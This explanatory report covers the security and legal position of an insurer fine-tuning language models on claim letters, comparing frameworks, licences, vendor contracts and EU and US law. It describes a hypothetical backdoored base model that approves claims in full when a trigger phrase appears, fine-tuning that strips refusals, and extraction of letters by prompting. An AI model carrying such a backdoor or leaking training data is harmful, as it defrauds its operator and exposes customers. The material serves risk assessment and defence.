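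The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles. A model provider trains and distributes models, and an orchestrated service provider runs a platform for using them. An application provider builds products on models, an AI customer uses AI services or products, and a cloud service provider supplies the underlying infrastructure. The definition of a model provider explicitly includes fine-tuned models, so it fits the insurer better than CoSAI's definition does. But it also refers to distributing models that others build on, so a company that tunes a model only for its own staff does not fully fit it.

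The choice of role determines how much work the insurer has to do. Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advise customers to obtain the provider's audit report or certificate and look for gaps that affect their own use. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) call for an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. They tell providers to focus on risks such as poor training data and weak resistance to attack.

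Under arrangement A, the insurer can't rely on a provider's report, because no provider has assessed the tuned model. It would have to commission an assessment or accept that the model hasn't been assessed. If it retunes every month to handle deletion requests, it would also have to decide which runs count as significant changes. A new base model or data from a new contractor would probably count, but removing five letters from the training data probably wouldn't.

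Under B and C, the insurer can ask the vendor for evidence. Vendors can answer the Alliance's questionnaire of 320 questions and submit a self-assessment to its public registry (STAR for AI Level 1), or have an outside auditor certify them (Level 2). Outside certification is much stronger evidence, but a certificate for a vendor's platform does not show whether the insurer's own letters contained planted examples.

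The table places the insurer in each framework. The placements under the Cloud Security Alliance depend on how strictly one reads "distributes".

| Framework | A: open weights, tuned in-house | B: open weights, tuned by a vendor | C: closed model, tuned by its vendor | D: closed model, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Scope 4 | Scope 4 | Scope 4 | Scope 3 |
| Microsoft | IaaS on rented servers | PaaS | PaaS | PaaS, or SaaS for a finished application |
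| CoSAI | IaaS on rented servers | PaaS | PaaS | PaaS, or SaaS for a finished application |
| Cloud Security Alliance | AI customer, with most of a model provider's work | AI customer | AI customer | AI customer |

If the insurer downloads the tuned weights under B and runs them itself, the first column applies to everything that happens afterwards. The insurer may also count as an application provider in any column if it builds the software that claims handlers use.

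### The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Markovic reports that the guidance groups 30 specific types of risk into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

The two companies argue that open and closed models share many risks, and that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". The main difference is who supplies the controls. The publisher of an open model can't enforce its safeguards on every copy, so an organisation that holds the weights may have to supply controls that a provider would otherwise run.

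The guidance also recommends establishing a model's origin, using a cryptographic signature if there is one, before testing its behaviour. If the publisher did not sign the model, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk. The insurer would then list that risk in its register, with the name of someone responsible for it. Without an entry, managers might conclude from a successful safety test that the model's origin no longer mattered.

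Both companies have a commercial interest in these conclusions. In July 2026, they and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in urging US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models broadly (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). The claim that openness does not determine risk supports that campaign. They also sell products that supply the missing controls. NVIDIA, for example, describes model signing as a key component of its enterprise AI software.

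These interests are a reason to be cautious about the products the companies recommend, but the central conclusion has independent support. Researchers have repeatedly shown that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and CoSAI also describes IaaS as requiring the customer to supply all guardrails and monitoring.

### What open licences leave to the user

Frameworks do not determine who pays for a failure. CoSAI leaves liability and enforcement to contracts, regulation and internal policy, and advises organisations to make sure their contracts cover both. Its implementation plan includes adding tables of responsibilities to vendor contracts. The insurer can do this under B and C, where it has a vendor to negotiate with. Under A, its only agreement with the publisher is usually a standard licence.

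OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence that provides the work "WITHOUT WARRANTIES OR CONDITIONS OF ANY KIND". The licence makes the user solely responsible for deciding whether the work is appropriate to use, and it excludes the contributors' liability for damages, including for negligence. The MIT licence has similar terms.

Apache 2.0 excludes the publisher's liability except where the law requires it, such as for deliberate and grossly negligent acts. A publisher that knowingly released a backdoored model might be unable to rely on the exclusion. The insurer would still have to prove what the publisher knew, possibly in a foreign court. The exception would be much harder to use if a poisoned web page had caused the backdoor without the publisher's knowledge.

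Anyone who redistributes an Apache-licensed model may offer a warranty or indemnity and charge for it, but only on their own behalf, so the promise does not bind the original publisher. A vendor under B could therefore accept risks that the publisher refused, though the insurer has to find that promise in the vendor's contract.

Some publishers write their own licences. Under the Llama 3.1 Community License, Meta also supplies the model "as is" and excludes its liability for lost profits and indirect losses. Unlike Apache and MIT, the licence requires ordinary users to "indemnify and hold harmless Meta" against third parties' claims related to their use of the model. If a customer sued Meta over a letter written by the insurer's tuned Llama, the insurer might have to cover Meta's costs.

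Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that organisations hosting open models themselves may have no indemnity for output that is harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory, or that infringes intellectual property. It suggests human review, documentation and technical checks, and advises organisations to plan for liability that no model provider has agreed to share. The insurer could do this by setting money aside or checking whether its own insurance covers errors by a model it trained.

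### What to look for in a vendor's contract

A paid service can give the insurer rights that a free download does not, but the price list and security documentation contain little about them. AWS advises customers who fine-tune to check both the service provider's terms and the model provider's terms for using the model within that service. An insurer that has Llama fine-tuned on a vendor's platform needs to read both the vendor's contract and Meta's licence, because the contract may promise a secure service while the licence disclaims responsibility for the model.

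Security commitments are most useful when they are in the contract, because a vendor can change what it says on its website. The insurer should look for commitments on encryption, isolation between customers, deletion of checkpoints and staff access. CoSAI suggests asking a platform provider for its incident response times, a summary of its penetration tests and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines how well the provider's controls worked over a period. It suggests asking a model provider for documentation of the training data, results of adversarial testing and a software bill of materials. The publisher of a free model download has usually not promised to supply any of these.

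A breach-notice clause sets how quickly the vendor must tell the customer about an incident, and when that period starts matters as much as its length. A promise of notice within 48 hours of confirming a breach could leave the insurer uninformed for weeks while the vendor investigates. The insurer has its own legal deadlines, so it needs the notice period to start when the vendor reasonably suspects that someone has reached its data. The contract should also require the vendor to preserve its logs and share the relevant ones.

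A liability cap limits how much the vendor pays even when it is clearly at fault. Suppose the insurer pays a vendor €30,000 a year and the contract caps damages at one year's fees. If a leak at the vendor costs the insurer €2 million in investigation, customer notification and compensation, the insurer would recover at most 1.5% of its loss. A cap of ten years' fees would still cover only 15%. Fine-tuning a small model is cheap, so a cap based on fees can be far smaller than the harm that 40,000 leaked letters could cause. The insurer should negotiate a separate, higher cap for data breaches, or treat the vendor's promise as having little financial value.

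Under an indemnity, the vendor agrees to cover certain claims that other people bring against the customer. AI vendors mostly advertise indemnities for copyright. These would help if a newspaper sued the insurer because the model reproduced an article from the vendor's training data. They would not normally cover a complaint from one of the insurer's own customers that the model revealed a diagnosis, because that is a privacy claim.

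Fine-tuning can also take a copyright claim outside the indemnity. Vendors commonly exclude claims caused by the customer's data or changes to the model. If the tuned model copies a surveyor's report that was pasted into an old claim letter, the vendor can reasonably blame the training file. It may be impossible to tell whether other infringing text came from the base model or from the tuning. The insurer should ask whether the indemnity still covers a tuned model, who has to prove the source of the text, and whether changing the default filters would cost the insurer its protection.

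### A backdoored base model

Suppose the insurer's base model contains a backdoor. When a claimant's email includes a particular phrase, the model drafts a letter accepting the claim in full. Staff approve several of these letters, and the insurer pays out €300,000 before anyone sees the pattern.

Under arrangement A, the insurer has to withdraw the model, review past letters, choose another base model and repeat the fine-tuning. It should also alert the publisher and the hub, since other users may have the same model. It is unlikely to recover money from the publisher unless it can overcome the licence's exclusions. It has a better chance of recovering money from the claimants who knowingly used the phrase, because they committed fraud and it has their names and bank details.

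Under B, the vendor should remove the base model from its catalogue and warn its other customers. The insurer still has to stop using its tuned version, including any copy it downloaded. The insurer's claim against the vendor depends on what the vendor promised. If the contract says only that the vendor hosts the author's version, the vendor can argue that it did so. If the vendor promised to scan catalogue models for backdoors, the insurer would have a stronger case, although a vendor that ran a reasonable scan and missed the backdoor might still have kept its promise.

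Under C, the same company made, tuned and hosted the model. It can repair or withdraw the model for everyone, and the insurer has only one company to pursue. They would probably dispute causation. The vendor could argue that someone planted the behaviour in the insurer's letters, and the insurer can't inspect the weights to disprove this.

Testing the untuned model with the same phrase would give some evidence of where the fault began. If that model also accepts the claim, the fault was there before the insurer's training. If it behaves normally, the vendor may still be at fault, because a publisher can prepare a model so that harmful behaviour appears only after fine-tuning. A better test is to tune the same base model on letters from trusted sources. If the backdoor appears again, the insurer's other letters are unlikely to be the cause. The insurer can run this test at any time under A,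 but under C it needs the vendor to keep the base model available for tuning.

### Leaked claim letters

In the second incident, 500 of the insurer's claim letters appear on a public website. Under arrangement A, a thief may have copied the training folder, or extracted the letters from a stolen adapter or by prompting the model. In each case the insurer has to close the leak, find out which customers are affected and, where the law requires it, inform them and the authorities. Apart from the thief, it might have a claim only against a supplier whose failure let the thief in, such as the company it rents servers from.

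Under B and C, the source of the leak largely determines who is responsible. If an intruder took the training file from the vendor's storage, the vendor has to contain the breach, preserve evidence and notify the insurer as the contract requires. The insurer still has to deal with its customers, but can claim its losses from the vendor up to the cap. If a claims handler extracted the letters by prompting the tuned model, the vendor would probably owe nothing, because the insurer was responsible for managing the model's users and removing confidential details before training.

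Under B, if the vendor keeps a checkpoint after the insurer downloads the weights and the model is later leaked or stolen, either company's copy could be the source, and each would have a reason to blame the other. The insurer can avoid this by having the vendor delete its copies and confirm the deletion date in writing, and by logging every access to its own copy.

The table summarises the likely position in both incidents. The insurer's right to recover money from a vendor depends on the wording of its contract.

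| | A: tuned in-house | B: open model tuned by a vendor | C: closed model tuned by its vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Backdoor:** who acts | Insurer | Vendor removes the base model; insurer replaces its tuned version | Vendor repairs or withdraws the model; insurer reviews its letters |
| **Backdoor:** who should warn others | Insurer warns the publisher and hub | Whoever finds it warns the other; vendor warns its customers | Whoever finds it warns the other; vendor warns its customers |
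| **Backdoor:** who might pay | Fraudulent claimants; rarely the publisher | Fraudulent claimants; vendor if it broke a promise to vet the model | Fraudulent claimants; vendor up to its cap, if the insurer can prove the cause |
| **Leak:** who acts | Insurer | Whoever lost the data; insurer also deals with its customers | Whoever lost the data; insurer also deals with its customers |
| **Leak:** who should notify | Insurer notifies customers and authorities as the law requires | Vendor notifies the insurer of its own breaches; insurer handles the rest | Vendor notifies the insurer of its own breaches; insurer handles the rest |
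| **Leak:** who might pay | The thief, or a supplier at fault | Vendor up to its cap, if the data came from its systems | Vendor up to its cap, if the data came from its systems |

In both incidents, customers will usually complain to the insurer first, because they have no contract with the publisher or the vendor and may not know that either exists. CoSAI cites an airline whose chatbot contradicted the airline's own policy on fares for bereaved passengers. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer $812.02. An insurer whose model sends a wrong letter should likewise expect to compensate the customer first and argue with its suppliers afterwards.

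## What the law assigns to publishers, vendors and fine-tuning organisations

A contract can decide which company bears a loss, but it usually can't release a company from duties it owes to regulators or the public. Under European Union law, the insurer is responsible for its customers' data whether it tunes the model itself (arrangement A) or has a vendor tune it (B and C). Several EU laws also place extra duties on anyone who modifies a product, and each law has its own test for how large the change must be.

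The table shows when the main EU rules apply, as of early December 2026.

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Since 25 May 2018 |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), for financial companies | Since 17 January 2025 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
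| AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products first sold or used after 9 December 2026 |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

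### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them. A model's provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Fine-tuning can create a new model under the Act, but the Act does not specify when the company that tuned it becomes its provider.

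Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original.

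For some large language models with a dense design, which use all their parameters on every token, the Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. Suppose the insurer's model is dense. It has 8 billion parameters, and its training processes 60 million tokens. If the publisher trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens, the two figures are:

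- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations
- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is a third of the original compute, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations, and the insurer is about 80,000 times below it. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. The insurer would have to process 5 trillion tokens, equivalent to 10 billion claim letters, to reach the threshold. LoRA also needs fewer operations than the formula assumes.

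If the publisher has not disclosed its compute and the insurer can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, which is still more than 11,000 times the insurer's figure. For a model with systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models, it is a third of 10²⁵. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that fine-tuners become model providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

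An insurer that crossed the threshold would have a provider's duties even if it kept the model in-house. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for a process that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights. Handling insurance claims probably qualifies. The insurer's duties would cover only its own modification, so it would document the tuning and summarise the letters, not the publisher's 15 trillion tokens. Under arrangement C, the vendor might count as the modifier instead, because the Commission considers who controls the weights.

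Compute is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model's safety. Training on ten harmful examples, which takes almost no compute, was enough to undo most of the refusals in one open model. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could in principle decide that a much smaller run had significantly changed the risk of a very powerful model, though it is unlikely to decide this about an 8-billion-parameter model that writes claim letters. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

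### What publishers of open models still owe

The AI Act exempts publishers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative if they are based elsewhere. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A publisher loses the exemptions if its model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Training the insurer's base model used about a fourteenth of that.

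The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the publisher can't charge for access. Apache 2.0 meets the licence conditions. The Llama 3.1 licence probably doesn't, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, and the Commission cites limits based on user numbers as an example of a disqualifying restriction.

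A publisher with a restrictive licence must give the insurer documentation, while one with a fully open licence may give much less. The training summary describes the content only in general terms, so it would not reveal a few hundred poisoned documents.

Regulators have begun to check whether publishers meet these duties. *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless, reports that the EU's AI Office first used its new powers in late August. The Office asked model providers how they prevent theft of their models, and questioned more than 30 companies that had published no training summary. These requests concern the providers' conduct and do not certify that any model is safe to download.

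### How a new purpose can create a high-risk system

Article 25 of the AI Act concerns AI systems and has no compute threshold. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one, or if it changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. It can also become the provider by putting its own name on someone else's high-risk system, though the Act then lets the companies divide the duties differently by contract.

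*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that connects a general-purpose chat system to a template for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, even though the model's weights are unchanged. The insurer could therefore take on more duties by writing a new prompt than by training on 40,000 letters.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance, but not drafting letters about motor claims. If the insurer later used the same model to score health insurance applicants, it would need risk management, records, human oversight and a formal assessment of the system. Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components, so checking the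 base model for backdoors would become part of a legal duty.

Schnurr describes one unclear case, in which HR staff rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise and compare CVs. It is also unclear whether routine retraining on fresh data counts as a substantial modification when it slightly changes how the system treats different groups. Much depends on whether the provider anticipated the change in its original assessment, so a company that plans to retrain a high-risk system every month should include the retraining in that assessment. Schnurr argues against a low threshold because it would turn many ordinary users into providers. Microsoft and Apple support the series in which the paper appears and would benefit from that reading, but the concern is reasonable for a small company with one general-purpose assistant.

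When a customer turns a vendor's system into a high-risk one, the vendor must share information and cooperate unless it has clearly prohibited that change. Suppliers of components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and help they will provide. Free open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but general-purpose models are not, even if they are free. It is hard to see how a publisher could sign agreements with everyone who downloads its model. The Omnibus added fines for breaching either duty.

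Even if its use is not high-risk, the insurer may have a smaller duty. A company that builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is that system's provider, and providers of text-generating systems must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. The Omnibus gave providers until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems on the market before August. Help with standard editing is exempt, but drafting a whole letter from the facts of a claim probably goes beyond that.

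### Who is responsible for personal data

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. These roles depend on what each company actually does, so a contract that labels the vendor as controller does not make it one.

| Party | A: tuned in-house | B: open model tuned by a vendor | C: closed model tuned by its vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
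| Insurer | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| Vendor or cloud host | Processor, if the insurer rents servers | Processor | Processor |
| Publisher of the base model | No role for the letters | No role for the letters | Same company as the vendor |

A vendor that used the letters to improve its own models would become a controller for that use, because the purpose would be its own. The publisher has no legal role with respect to the letters because it never receives them, but it may be the controller for personal data in the text it trained its model on.

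The insurer needs a legal basis for training on the letters, because collecting them to settle claims does not automatically allow it to use them for another purpose. Descriptions of injuries are health data, which companies may use only under specific exceptions. The Court of Justice has held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together without separating them, one sensitive item can bring the whole set under the stricter rules. Removing medical details before training therefore reduces both the legal risk and the chance of a leak.

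The GDPR also limits how far a contract can protect the insurer when data leaks. If a vendor and the insurer are both responsible for the same damage, a customer can claim full compensation from either, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other. The Court has held that fear of misuse after a breach can itself count as damage. A contract that caps the vendor's payments at €30,000 does not affect the customer's claim or a regulator's fine, which for security failures can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

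### Whether the tuned model is itself personal data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that authorities can't treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, even if it looks nothing like the original text.

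A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or that queries would produce such data, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. The company must supply evidence, which can include its data cleaning, training method and tests against known attacks. A model built to answer questions about named people in its training data can't qualify as anonymous.

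The insurer would struggle to meet this test with a model trained on real letters, because researchers have repeatedly extracted personal details from fine-tuned models. The insurer would have a better case if it replaced the names and details with invented ones before training and then tested the result. Limiting access to the model also helps, since the EDPB considers the context in which a company uses a model.

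If the model isn't anonymous, the GDPR applies to the adapter file as well as to the letters used to train it. Storing the adapter, sending it to a vendor and keeping old checkpoints all count as processing personal data. Emailing a 17-megabyte adapter to the wrong person may be a personal data breach, even if the email includes none of the letters.

### Using a base model that someone else trained unlawfully

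The publisher may have broken the GDPR when it collected the original training data. If personal data remains in the weights, the EDPB expects a company that deploys such a model to check appropriately how it was developed, including where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough the more the company's use could harm the people in the data.

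For a widely used base model, this check might involve reading the publisher's training summary, searching for regulators' decisions and keeping a dated note of the result. The insurer can't inspect 15 trillion tokens, and the EDPB does not ask it to. The insurer would have much less excuse if an authority had already ruled against the publisher. A licence statement that the data was lawful would be useful evidence but would not replace the check.

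If the base model is truly anonymous, the publisher's unlawful training does not by itself make the insurer's use unlawful. Otherwise, the national authority decides case by case. It can order the company that broke the law to delete some or all of the dataset or, if proportionate, the model. If the publisher had to delete the base model, copies would remain on thousands of other computers, and the effect on the insurer's tuned version would depend on the facts of the insurer's case.

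### Security, breach notice and erasure

Both controllers and processors must protect personal data in proportion to the risk. An insurer that uses a vendor must choose one with sufficient safeguards, and the law requires both to sign a contract covering matters such as confidentiality, deletion and help with customers' requests.

The insurer must notify its data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless harm to people is unlikely. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A processor must inform the controller of a breach without undue delay. Under the EDPB's separate guidance on breaches, the controller counts as aware once its processor has informed it, so a vendor's delay doesn't shorten the insurer's 72 hours, but it leaves customers unprotected for longer.

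Customers can ask the insurer to erase their data, and it normally has one month to tell them what it has done. The insurer may need to keep the original letters for accounting or a legal dispute, but those needs would rarely justify keeping them in a training set. Monthly retraining is only just frequent enough, because a request that arrives the day after a run would wait almost a month for the next one.

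It is unsettled whether suppressing a customer's details satisfies a request for erasure when they cannot be removed from the model's weights. The EDPB lists techniques meant to remove or suppress personal data after training among voluntary measures that go beyond legal requirements, but it does not say that they satisfy such a request. Retraining is therefore still the safer option.

### Product liability

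The revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software and AI, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof that they were careless. An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can presume some of these when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

It compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data that they don't use for work. It does not compensate companies or cover purely financial losses. An insurer that paid €300,000 in false claims because of a backdoor therefore couldn't claim compensation from the publisher under these rules, and a customer who missed a deadline because of a wrong letter probably couldn't claim compensation from the insurer.

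The result could be different if the insurer offered customers an emergency assistant built on its tuned model. Suppose the assistant tells someone with a flooded kitchen that it is safe to turn the electricity back on, and that person is injured. They could try to claim from the insurer as the assistant's manufacturer. Neither a contract nor a disclaimer in the app could exclude that liability, and the insurer couldn't reduce it by showing that an attacker had exploited a defect in the assistant.

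The directive does not cover free open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the whole product. It is less clear how this applies to a large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. If courts treat this as a commercial activity, an "as is" licence would not protect the publisher from an injured person's claim.

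Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where no product safety rule defines a substantial modification, a change counts as one if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen, and creates or increases a hazard. The directive sets no compute threshold, and the European Commission states that its AI Act guidelines do not apply to liability law. A short fine-tuning run that removes a model's refusals could therefore make a company liable as a manufacturer, even if the run uses far less compute than the AI Act threshold for becoming a model provider.

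### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the EU market. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess risks, check the components they use (including open-source ones), and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. They already have to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and send a fuller report within 72 hours.

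An insurer that uses its model only internally is not a manufacturer under this law, because it doesn't supply the model to anyone. It would become one by selling an app that contained the model. The law mostly excludes cloud services that aren't part of a product, so it does little to regulate managed fine-tuning.

The Cyber Resilience Act exempts free software outside commercial activity, and merely hosting such software on a public site does not count as supplying it. It is unclear whether model weights count as software, because the Act defines software as computer code and a safetensors file contains only numbers. Python files in the same repository are clearly code. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical help for manufacturers and developers.

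The new reporting duty would not have sped up the late advisory for the Transformers flaw, because researchers knew of no attacks that used it. The malicious LiteLLM releases of 2026 are closer to the incidents manufacturers must report. Manufacturers report to the authorities first, so the insurer still has to follow its suppliers' own security notices.

### Financial and health rules, and the United States

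DORA applies to most EU insurers and sets stricter rules on outside technology suppliers than general law does. An insurer that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations "at all times". It must keep a register of its technology contracts, and each contract must state where the supplier processes data and require the supplier to help after an incident. If the service supports a critical function, the insurer also needs audit rights and a plan for leaving the supplier.

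These rules fit arrangements B and C. The publisher of a free download provides no continuing service, so the insurer has nobody to audit and must manage the risk within its own systems. DORA can also shorten the reporting time after an incident. The insurer must notify its financial supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A leak of claim letters could require separate reports to two authorities with different deadlines.

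The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR or the AI Act, so duties depend largely on the industry and the state. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires a health insurer to sign a business associate agreement before a vendor handles patient information on its behalf. The vendor then has security duties of its own and must report a breach to the insurer within 60 days. A cloud company that stores the letters needs an agreement even under arrangement A, but a publisher that never receives them does not. HIPAA generally does not cover motor insurers, even when their letters describe the same injuries.

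The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can also act against companies that mislead people about their data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete users' photos and the face recognition models built with them. An American insurer could face a similar order if it promised customers it would use their letters only to settle claims, then fine-tuned a model on them.

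State laws on frontier models (the most powerful ones) are very unlikely to apply to the insurer. California's SB 53 covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, about 35 million times the insurer's figure. The definition appears to count only the developer's own compute, so fine-tuning someone else's frontier model would not be enough to qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers large developers. The main duties in both laws apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Many insurers exceed that threshold, but revenue alone does not make a company a frontier developer.
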